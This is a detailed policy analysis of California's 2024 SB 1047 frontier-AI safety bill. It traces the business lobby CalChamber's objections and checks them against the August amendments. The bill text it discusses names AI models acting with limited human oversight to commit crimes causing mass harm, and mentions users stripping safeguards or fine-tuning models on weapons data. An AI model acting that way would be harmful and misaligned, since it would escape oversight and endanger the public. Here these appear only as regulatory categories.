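# Ronak Daylami and CalChamber's response to the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047

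## SB 1047 and the coalition's case against it before August 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions before training and release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

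The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's largest general business lobby, opposed the bill from March until the veto. Its advocate Ronak Daylami signed the opposition letters on behalf of a coalition of business and technology associations. In August, Wiener removed or softened several provisions that industry had attacked. The AI developer Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but CalChamber remained opposed. To judge whether CalChamber took proper account of the changes, readers first need to know what the bill had required and what the coalition had said against it.

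### Timeline in 2024

- 7 February: Wiener introduced the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passed it, 32–1.
- 5–9 August: the bill went to the suspense file of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a list where bills that would cost the state money wait until the committee rules on them together.
- 15 August: the committee passed the bill, with substantial amendments.
- 28 August: the Assembly passed it, 48–16.
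- 29 August: the Senate concurred in the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoed it.

CalChamber (2024) gives these vote counts in its annual record of legislators' votes. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August, so each objection has to be read against the version of the bill that was current when it was made.

### What the bill required

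*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, is the best guide to the bill as it stood that summer. It describes the bill with the amendments Wiener accepted that day.

The bill applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same two requirements in July. The committee's staff estimated that training the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth as much computation as the bill's threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. If they used fewer, the original developer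 stayed responsible for the altered copy.

The bill's concern was "critical harm", which had four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
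- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and specify the tests that would establish this and the conditions for a shutdown. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, listed much the same requirements in July. Before release, the developer had to assess the finished model and add safeguards, and the bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

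The bill also required developers to certify compliance to the state within 30 days of releasing a model, under penalty of perjury, which makes a knowingly false sworn statement a crime. They would have had to certify again every year, and from 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

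Full shutdown, which opponents called a "kill switch", meant stopping a covered model, its training, and every derivative the developer controlled. The limit to derivatives under the developer's control mattered to open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models and cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

The bill also imposed a know-your-customer requirement on cloud companies that operated computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and usable for training AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an early version, gives the same figures. A cluster of the minimum size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered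 model, the operator had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and then assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training.

Only the Attorney General, not private citizens, could sue to enforce the developers' duties. A court could order damages, a shutdown, or the deletion of a model in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certifications, accredited auditors, issued guidance and, from 2027, adjusted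 the computing threshold, but it could not change the cost threshold.

### Ronak Daylami and the coalition

Daylami is an attorney who, according to CalChamber, joined the organisation in March 2022 as a policy advocate specialising in privacy and was its staff contact on SB 1047. She had earlier been chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which took up the bill in June 2024. She signed the coalition's letters of 26 March, 8 May and 6 September "on behalf of" the associations listed beneath her name, so the letters state the associations' position, which is not necessarily her own.

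Eight associations signed in March and ten in May. Fourteen signed CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) in September, two weeks after CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) had urged Assembly members to vote no. Eight names appear in both May and September:

- the Association of National Advertisers
- CalChamber
- the California Land Title Association
- the Civil Justice Association of California
- the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA)
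- the Insights Association
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group
- TechNet

The California Manufacturers and Technology Association and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) signed in May but not in September. SIIA still opposed the bill and had sent its *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) to the governor on 30 August. The manufacturers' reason for not signing is unclear. The six new signatories were the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce, the California branch of the National Association of Women Business Owners, the National Venture Capital Association, Tech San Diego and the Technology Councils of North America. No company that trains AI models signed any of the three letters in its own name.

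### The objections of 8 May

Most of the coalition's arguments were already in the March letter, published by CCIA (2024). The May letter, available from SIIA (2024), went to the Senate Appropriations Committee and addressed the 30 April version of the bill. The letter's objections fall into six categories.

1. Federal primacy. The coalition held that AI safety was a national matter and that Washington was already dealing with it. A White House executive order of October 2023 required developers of high-risk models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines. A separate Californian standard would fragment the rules. The coalition wanted NIST to finish first.
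2. Vague standards. The April text covered models above 10^26 operations and also any model of "similar or greater performance", with no cost floor. The coalition called that second category unclear and predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that size was a poor measure of risk, because a small malicious model would escape and a large responsible one would not. It found similar trouble in "hazardous capability" (the forerunner of critical harm), in "reasonable margin for safety", and in a duty to report "unsafe" model behaviour that the bill did not define.
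3. Developer liability and open source. Developers could face liability for what others did with their models, including people who had stripped out the safeguards. The coalition thought that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Shutdown and incident reporting would, in its view, deter open-source release, since a developer cannot monitor every downstream copy.
4. Cloud operators' duties. The word "operates" could describe the owner of a cluster, of its software, or of a single rented instance. Operators would have to collect personal data, predict what customers intended and install a kill switch, while federal agencies were developing know-your-customer rules of their own.
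5. The new agency. The Frontier Model Division would invent tests and benchmarks that might conflict with those of NIST and the international standards body ISO. It would also hold sensitive company information, which the coalition thought safer with the companies.
6. Perjury and other penalties. Developers would have to certify, on pain of criminal liability, something that the coalition considered nearly impossible to know. It objected as well to model deletion and to the 10 and 30 percent penalties, which "could amount to many millions".

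### How the coalition judged the April amendments

Wiener amended the bill three times in April, and the coalition responded in its May letter. Earlier versions had required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model would have no hazardous capability. The new text instead allowed a developer to decide whether the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The coalition dismissed this as "a distinction without a difference" because the definition of the exemption mirrored that of the old determination, and a developer who could not claim the exemption faced the same duties as one who could not make the determination, including full shutdown. As an argument about consequences, this is hard to fault, since the April change made the step optional but kept the same duties for developers who did not take it.

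The coalition accepted that other changes had more substance. The Attorney General no longer had to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken the law, and could now choose whether to sue after finding a violation. But the bill now expressly allowed punitive damages. It also required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modification of a model, and to run an internal channel where employees could raise concerns anonymously and get monthly replies. The Frontier Model Division now also had to issue guidance on thresholds by July 2026.

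The coalition concluded, "None of these changes mitigate concerns we have raised", and said some made matters worse. That conclusion is understandable for the punitive damages and the added duties. It is less convincing for the change to the Attorney General's role, which gave developers some relief on the sixth objection. The coalition described that change accurately but did not acknowledge the relief.

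### The June and July hearings

One of the coalition's arguments did influence legislators. The March letter argued that developers faced "a perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model in order to test it, but could not begin training until they had ruled out hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a later version of this argument in June in explaining why it was abolishing the limited duty exemption. Developers no longer had to certify a model that did not yet exist, but every developer of a covered model now had to meet the full set of duties.

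The committee's staff also gave the third objection some support, doubting that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much fine-tuning by others. By their rough figures, a model's behaviour can start to change after training on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), while leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion. They proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold later.

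Daylami testified at that hearing for CalChamber "in strong opposition", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She said that CalChamber was still reviewing the amendments, and that they were the most substantial to date and had a more straightforward structure, but did "very little" to ease its fundamental concerns. She cited arbitrary thresholds, liability for downstream misuse, severe penalties and unworkable duties before and after training, and she objected to the Frontier Model Division's new power over the threshold. She said the shutdown duty was clearer than before but could still apply to uses of a model that posed no danger.

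Daylami's answers to questions were more tentative. Asked what harm the bill would do, she said that a business might choose to develop AI in a neighbouring state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to meet the European Union's stricter AI Act could not also comply with SB 1047. Daylami said that CalChamber had not had time to compare the two. She had heard that SB 1047 went further in some respects but could not confirm this. Bauer-Kahan then asked which enforceable federal rule the bill would contradict. Daylami named none, and said that CalChamber wanted to see what the federal work produced before deciding whether to build on it. The exchange showed a weakness in the first objection, which in June 2024 rested more on voluntary guidance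 and an executive order than on binding rules for developers.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the committee he estimated that testing would take weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. METR took no position on the bill.

At the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, CalChamber's witness was Laura Bennett, not Daylami. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she compared the bill to a law that made engine designers certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and then held them automatically liable. Wiener answered that the bill demanded no guarantee and imposed no strict liability (liability without fault), and that carmakers already have to follow safety protocols when they design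 engines. They disagreed partly over what the text meant. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" against "unreasonable risk", which is weaker than a guarantee.

In early August, as the bill reached the suspense file, CalChamber restated its case in a news article. It wrote that SB 1047 required a "positive safety determination" before training and would place the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. Both descriptions were out of date. The coalition itself had noted in its May letter that the positive safety determination had been dropped, and the June amendments had moved the division to another agency.

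## What the August amendments removed, and what CalChamber said of it

### Anthropic's requests and the amendments of 15 August

Many of the August changes trace back to a letter that Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. If only some were made, the company "may or may not" support the bill.

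Anthropic agreed that developers of the largest models should have safety and security protocols and an incentive to make them work. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state acts against a developer for breaking the bill's rules before any harm has occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices in AI safety, so a state agency might prescribe the wrong ones. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols, and share liability for a catastrophe if a substandard protocol materially contributed to it. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company had no protocol, did not follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or had a model that posed an imminent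 catastrophic risk.

The committee passed the amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In a fuller statement in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he acknowledged that they did not include every change the company had requested but said they addressed its core concerns.

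The bill's text supports him on most points. The last version before the committee vote is the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two amended versions after the vote, dated 19 and 22 August, and the Legislature passed the final text at the end of the month.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final text meet it? |
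|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Restrict pre-harm enforcement | Partly |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Stop requiring developers to specify exact tests before training | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing the full one with the state | Yes |
| Weigh the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
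| Remove the duty to publish uniform prices for models and computing power | Yes |
| Drop whistleblower duties that extended to contractors | Partly |
| Remove the know-your-customer requirement | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | No |
| Remove "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm | No |

### The Frontier Model Division

The July text placed the Division within the Government Operations Agency, supervised by a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Besides handling certifications, guidance and the computing threshold, the Division would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations, published anonymised incident reports, charged fees and drafted model jury instructions. The coalition had objected in May that such a body might contradict NIST and would hold sensitive company information.

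The final text has no Division. The existing Government Operations Agency took over updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called these the Division's three most important responsibilities in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final text also omits the fees and the jury instructions. The Board stayed and grew to nine members, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. It had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

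These changes partly met the coalition's objection. The agency's safety guidance and audit rules had to be at least consistent with guidance from NIST and its U.S. AI Safety Institute. The July text had not required this of the Division's guidance. Developers also no longer had to give the state their full safety protocols. They would publish a redacted copy, send the same copy to the Attorney General, and show the original on request. In May, the coalition had asked that companies keep such documents themselves.

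In other respects the state's role grew. The agency would set binding requirements for audits, while the Division could only have issued guidance. Annual outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, a change that Calvin's overview leaves out. The agency had until January 2027 to issue its audit regulations, so the first audits could have taken place before the regulations existed. In its letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) was still concerned about pre-harm enforcement through the audits and the agency.

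CalChamber could therefore have argued that the regulator had survived in a smaller form, but neither its floor alert of 23 August nor its veto request of 6 September mentions the Division, the agency or the Board. A change in how the coalition explained the bill's costs suggests that it knew the Division had been removed. Its May letter, on SIIA's website, put the costs to the state in the tens of millions of dollars, citing the expense of setting up the Division and a public computing cluster as well as lost tax revenue. The veto request from CalChamber (2024) and its allies gave the same figure but attributed it to lost tax revenue alone.

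### Penalty of perjury

The July text required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In May, the coalition had doubted that anyone could be certain enough to sign.

In the final text, the certification became a "statement of compliance" submitted to the Attorney General. The signatory and the timetable stayed the same, and so did most of the contents: assessments of the critical harms the model might cause and of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and an account of how the officer had checked compliance. Only the new criminal liability disappeared. The official digest of the July text listed an expansion of the crime of perjury, which is absent from the final digest. Lying to the state would still have carried risks under existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies, which Calvin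 pointed to.

This is the only change that CalChamber credited in both documents, and in the veto request it placed perjury "at the edges of the bill". That description is defensible, since an executive who made an honest mistake would have committed no crime under either version. But the coalition had given the matter more prominence while the provision was in the bill, warning of "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" in the second paragraph of its May letter.

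### Civil penalties and injunctions

The change to civil penalties was larger. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not it had hurt anyone, with the same 10 and 30 percent maximums. But a court could grant an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

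The final text instead limited the percentage penalties to violations that caused harm of that kind or created an imminent risk, and it removed the express condition on injunctions. Breaches of the whistleblower rules that also violated the state's Labor Code carried a separate penalty, which did not depend on harm.

The amendments narrowed the penalties available before a model caused harm, but widened the injunctions. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on computing power to train a model and released it without the required safety protocol, and the model harmed nobody and posed no imminent risk. Under the July text, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million but no injunction. Under the final text, it would have faced no civil penalty, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to comply. Calvin presented the change to injunctions as a simplification,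 because California courts already grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill no longer contained its own safeguard, so developers would have relied on that general law.

The new limit on penalties was also looser than the phrase "actual harm" might suggest. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, and property damage of any value was enough if the violation caused it.

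The limit also did not apply to companies that operated computing clusters, which could still face penalties when no harm had occurred. Their maximum penalties fell sharply, however. The July text had applied the same percentages to them as to developers. The final text capped penalties at $50,000 for a first violation of the know-your-customer rules, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

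In May the coalition had attacked the size of the penalties and the power to order a model's deletion. The final text kept the penalty percentages for developers but no longer named deletion or full shutdown as remedies, although a court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate. CalChamber mentioned none of this in the floor alert or the veto request, and it did not repeat the complaint about percentages. It seems to have dropped that objection without telling legislators or the governor that the bill had changed.

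### Timing of tests

Under the July text, before training began, a developer's protocol had to identify the tests and results that would show the model was acceptably safe. The protocol also had to give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Anthropic called this impractical because a training run can last several months and a developer cannot list every test in advance.

The final text required only a testing procedure before training. The developer would record the specific tests and their results before releasing the model, in enough detail for others to replicate them.

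A related change concerned testing. The July text imposed safety duties before any "use" of a model, which could be read to include testing it. Anthropic had warned of a "potential catch-22", and the coalition had given a similar warning in March about an earlier version. The final text exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, which gave the coalition much of what it wanted on this point.

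In the floor alert, CalChamber credited a change to "the timing of training", probably meaning these amendments, although they changed the timing of tests rather than training. Developers still had to put security measures, a shutdown capability and a written protocol in place before training. CalChamber left the timing example out of its veto request two weeks later.

### CalChamber's statements in order

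CalChamber first commented in its newsletter of 16 August, the day after the committee vote. CalChamber (2024) listed SB 1047 among the bills it opposed that had passed "with amendments", but did not describe the amendments. According to its summary, the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training, carried criminal penalties and set up a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology.

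The timing partly explains this. The first printed version of the amendments is dated 19 August, three days later, and an organisation might reasonably wait for the text before revising its summary, even though the Los Angeles Times had already reported that the Division and the perjury penalty were gone. The timing does not explain the two errors CalChamber had already made in early August, about the positive safety determination and the Division's place in the Department of Technology.

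On 23 August, after both amended versions had been published, CalChamber's newsletter ran nearly the same summary again. It still listed the Division, the criminal penalties and the positive safety determination. In its floor alert to Assembly members, dated the same day, CalChamber acknowledged that amendments had "touched on certain concerns", giving perjury as its first example. Legislators therefore received a more accurate account than the newsletter's readers did.

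Most likely, someone reused an old summary. Much of the wording dates back to a 3 April article in which CalChamber referred to the Division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview". Both August newsletters have "ambitious preview", so the second probably copied the misprint from the first. The coalition had made a similar mistake in its May letter. It began by saying that the bill required a positive safety determination, then explained a few paragraphs later that amendments had replaced the term.

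But someone had edited the newsletter. The entry for another bill, SB 399, took account of amendments by the same committee, and the SB 1047 entry had small changes of wording. Whoever edited it missed an opportunity to correct the summary. Carelessness fits these facts better than an attempt to mislead, since CalChamber was acknowledging the perjury change to legislators at the same time. Neither newsletter names Daylami, so they are poor evidence of what she understood.

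CalChamber (2024) corrected these errors in its 3 September newsletter, after both houses had voted. It no longer mentioned the Division, criminal penalties or a positive safety determination. However, it introduced a new error by saying that developers must "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise", when the bill required reasonable care.

CalChamber's veto request, signed by Daylami, followed three days later. The text of the bill had not changed since the floor alert, but CalChamber now described the amendments more dismissively. It said they had touched only on "certain issues at the edges of the bill" and that it would be "a mistake" to presume they had made any significant improvements. CalChamber introduced its examples in both documents with "e.g.", so it was not claiming to give a complete list. But it did not mention in either document that the bill no longer created a new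 division or that most penalties against developers now depended on harm or imminent risk.

CalChamber's underlying argument was that the bill was fundamentally flawed and that no amendment could fix it. This is a coherent reason to stay opposed, because lower penalties don't address an objection to the whole approach, but it does not show that the changes were insignificant.

Some other opponents acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill. In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it had been "amended substantially", then explained why they still objected. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was closer to CalChamber's view, telling the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

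CalChamber's language softened after Newsom vetoed the bill. In its veto request, it had written that SB 1047 "missed the mark entirely" in its approach to safety. After the veto, its president, Jennifer Barrera, said in a statement that the bill had "missed the mark in key ways" (CalChamber, 2024).

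## The objections CalChamber said remained, checked against the amended bill

In its floor alert of 23 August and its veto request of 6 September, CalChamber sorted its remaining "core concerns" about the bill into three groups: developers' liability and open-source models; cloud operators' duties and full shutdown; and vague or poorly targeted definitions. The California Legislature published the final wording on liability and cloud operators on 22 August, so CalChamber had a day to read it before sending the floor alert and two weeks before writing to the governor.

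### Liability for what others do with a model

CalChamber told Newsom that the bill would hold developers liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs, regardless of what other people had done to it. CalChamber also repeated Laura Bennett's July comparison of developers to engine designers, who would be "automatically liable" even if their engine had no defect.

Three of the August amendments bear on this claim. One replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard. The bill's July text had already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so it had not required a guarantee either. Under the final text, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar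 developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Another amendment tightened the test of causation. The July text covered harms that a model "caused or enabled". The final text changed this to "caused or materially enabled". It also excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin said the original developer would not be responsible if, for example, a malicious person turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions.

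The last of the three objections concerned fine-tuning. Under the July text, an outsider who fine-tuned a model became a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text also required that the computing power cost more than $10 million. The state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation.

CalChamber's description of developers as "automatically liable" is therefore wrong, because a developer had to break one of the bill's duties first, and most of those duties required only reasonable care. The rule closest to CalChamber's description was the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It did not mention care, so a developer might have tested a model diligently and still broken the rule by misjudging the risk. But the sponsors defined an unreasonable risk as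 one that a reasonable person would not accept, which is a much narrower standard than liability for every bad outcome.

CalChamber was right on the narrower point that misuse by a third party did not end the original developer's responsibility. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives as well as from the original model. It also had to reassess its safeguards every year, and the bill set no end date for this duty. The bill's final text voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to a model's users, so an open-source developer could not have protected itself by writing such a clause into its licence. CalChamber did not mention this provision, which would have supported its case better than the engine comparison.

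The bill would have deterred some open-source releases of large models, but the claim that it foreclosed them is also too strong. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer cannot recall it. If tests showed that inexpensive fine-tuning would let a model seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and no safeguard could prevent this, the bill would have barred its release, as intended. A developer whose tests found no such danger could still have published the model. How often the ban would have applied depended on how dangerous future models turned out to be, which nobody knew in 2024.

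### An example: fine-tuning on weapons data

CalChamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data that the original developer never used. The third party might, for instance, spend $2 million or $15 million on computing power.

In the $15 million case, whether the outsider would become a developer depends on the price of computing power, because the outsider had to pass both the cost test and the computation test. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, the ratio of the bill's two main thresholds, $15 million buys 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half of what the fine-tuning test required. The outsider would become a developer only if computing power cost half that much or less.

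| Outsider's fine-tuning | Who is a developer? | What the original developer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Only the original developer | Reasonable care against critical harm from its model, including through later modification |
| $15 million, under 3 × 10^25 operations | Only the original developer | The same, and the altered copy clearly counts as a derivative |
| $15 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Both, each for its own model | Its own model, including the risk that someone would use it to create another covered model |

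In all three cases, the bill required the original developer to write a protocol before training, explaining how its tests would deal with later modification. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. In this example, that could have meant fine-tuning the model in-house on similar weapons data to see how much real help it then gave.

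The state could have sought a civil penalty from the original developer only if the developer had broken one of these duties and the violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. If the developer skipped the tests and the outsider's copy then helped someone make a weapon, the Attorney General would have had a strong case. If skipping the tests caused no harm or imminent risk, the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction but not a penalty. A developer that tested carefully, found no unreasonable risk and added sensible safeguards would not have broken these duties, even if an attack followed.

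An outsider who spent $2 million would have had no duties under the bill, though other laws against making weapons would still have applied. An outsider who spent $15 million would have become a developer with the same duties as the original one, and would probably have breached them by releasing a model trained to help with weapons. The bill was unclear about whether this outsider's maximum penalty would depend only on the $15 million, which would make it $1.5 million for a first violation, or also on the cost of the original training.

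The $2 million case also shows an apparent drafting mistake. The final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The July text had no such gap, and the sponsors' summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have adopted that broader definition, since the bill called for liberal construction. Even under the literal reading, the original developer had to consider how others might modify its model and whether the model itself would materially enable a critical harm.

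### Cloud operators and full shutdown

The amendments did much less for cloud companies. The final text kept the July duties for operators of computing clusters, including the know-your-customer requirement that Anthropic had asked the legislature to remove. Operators had to identify large customers, assess their plans and be able to shut down their computing. They had to repeat their checks each time a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection. CalChamber could fairly call this objection unanswered, even though the maximum penalties for operators had fallen sharply.

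However, CalChamber's description of the duty was out of date. In both August and September, it quoted the phrase "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model", which appeared in the April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024). By 18 June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were describing a duty to assess whether the customer meant to *train* a covered model, and the final text also uses "train". The difference matters because many more businesses run large models than train them. The mistake was easy to make, as the sponsors' own summary also uses "deploy".

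CalChamber also argued that the requirement violated customers' privacy. It did not acknowledge that the August amendments had added a clause letting operators set reasonable requirements to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold. A corporate customer, for example, could give company contact details instead of an individual's. The concession was modest, since operators still had to collect payment details and log connections. CalChamber predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers, but did not estimate how many customers the rule would affect. That number would probably have been small, because the rule applied only to those using enough computing power to train a covered model.

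Full shutdown was a separate duty that applied to both developers and cloud operators. The bill let developers choose the technical method and the conditions for a shutdown, but they had to describe them in their protocols.

The amendments improved the shutdown provision in two ways. The July definition of a shutdown covered "a covered model" without specifying whose copies, while the final one covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee's staff had already read the bill this way in June, when they assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Under the final text, developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This partly addressed Daylami's complaint in June that the duty could reach uses of a model that posed no danger. Developers still had to build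 the capability before training began, so CalChamber's basic objection to a mandatory "kill switch" still applied.

### Phishing, reasonable care and certainty

CalChamber wrote that the bill defined critical harm so broadly that it included "automated phishing campaigns" (mass attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). An ordinary phishing campaign would not have qualified, because the relevant part of the definition required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model causing the harm also had to have acted with limited human oversight and done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

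A very large automated fraud could have met those conditions, so CalChamber's example was possible but misleading without the $500 million figure. An amendment in July made the example more plausible. Before then, the conduct had to amount to a serious or violent felony. Afterwards, it could be any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which includes many kinds of fraud.

CalChamber had a stronger case against the catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which it did not mention. Developers would have had to guess what the catch-all covered, and Anthropic had asked the legislature to delete it. The August amendments also broadened the definition of critical harm in one respect, which CalChamber did not mention either. The July text excluded harms from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, while the final text excluded them only if an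 ordinary person could reasonably find the information. Calvin explained that a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon would now clearly be within the bill's scope.

CalChamber objected to the reasonable care standard by asking whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" of a critical harm. The final text allowed developers to proceed in that case, because it barred release only when the risk was unreasonable. It also required every statement of compliance to assess the risk that the developer's protocol would prove insufficient, which makes sense only if developers could lawfully release models with some risk remaining.

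The reasonable care standard did leave uncertainty about what developers would have to do. Courts have applied it to cars, medicine and buildings for generations, but in 2024 they had no comparable experience with frontier AI models, and there were few developers whose practices could serve as a benchmark. Negligence law also tends to expect more care as the possible harm grows, so a jury might have expected a great deal where mass casualties were possible. The agency's safety guidance would have helped developers judge how much care was enough, but the first guidance was not due until January 2027, a year after penalties would have become available.

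### Size and cost as measures of danger

CalChamber also repeated its objection from May that computing power and cost were poor measures of danger, and that the bill was therefore both too broad and too narrow.

Newsom (2024) made a similar argument in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting.

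This was the only argument in CalChamber's three groups of objections that Newsom clearly adopted. He did not mention liability for other people's misuse, open-source models, customer privacy or the shutdown duty. He also rejected part of CalChamber's wider case. CalChamber had told him that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent", but he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

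The bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account how much computation had gone into models that were likely to cause or materially enable critical harm. Until then, the main threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations, although the coalition had predicted in May that it would be obsolete within a year. Raising the threshold could have exempted large but harmless models. Lowering it would have been less useful, because the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure, so a dangerous model that cost $40 million to train would have remained exempt.

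A threshold based on computation and cost had a practical advantage that CalChamber ignored. A developer can estimate both before training starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Several of the bill's duties began before training, so legislators needed a test that worked at that stage. They could have added a capability test before release to catch cheaper models that turned out to be dangerous, but that would have brought more companies under the bill, which CalChamber was not asking for.

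### "Broken at its core"

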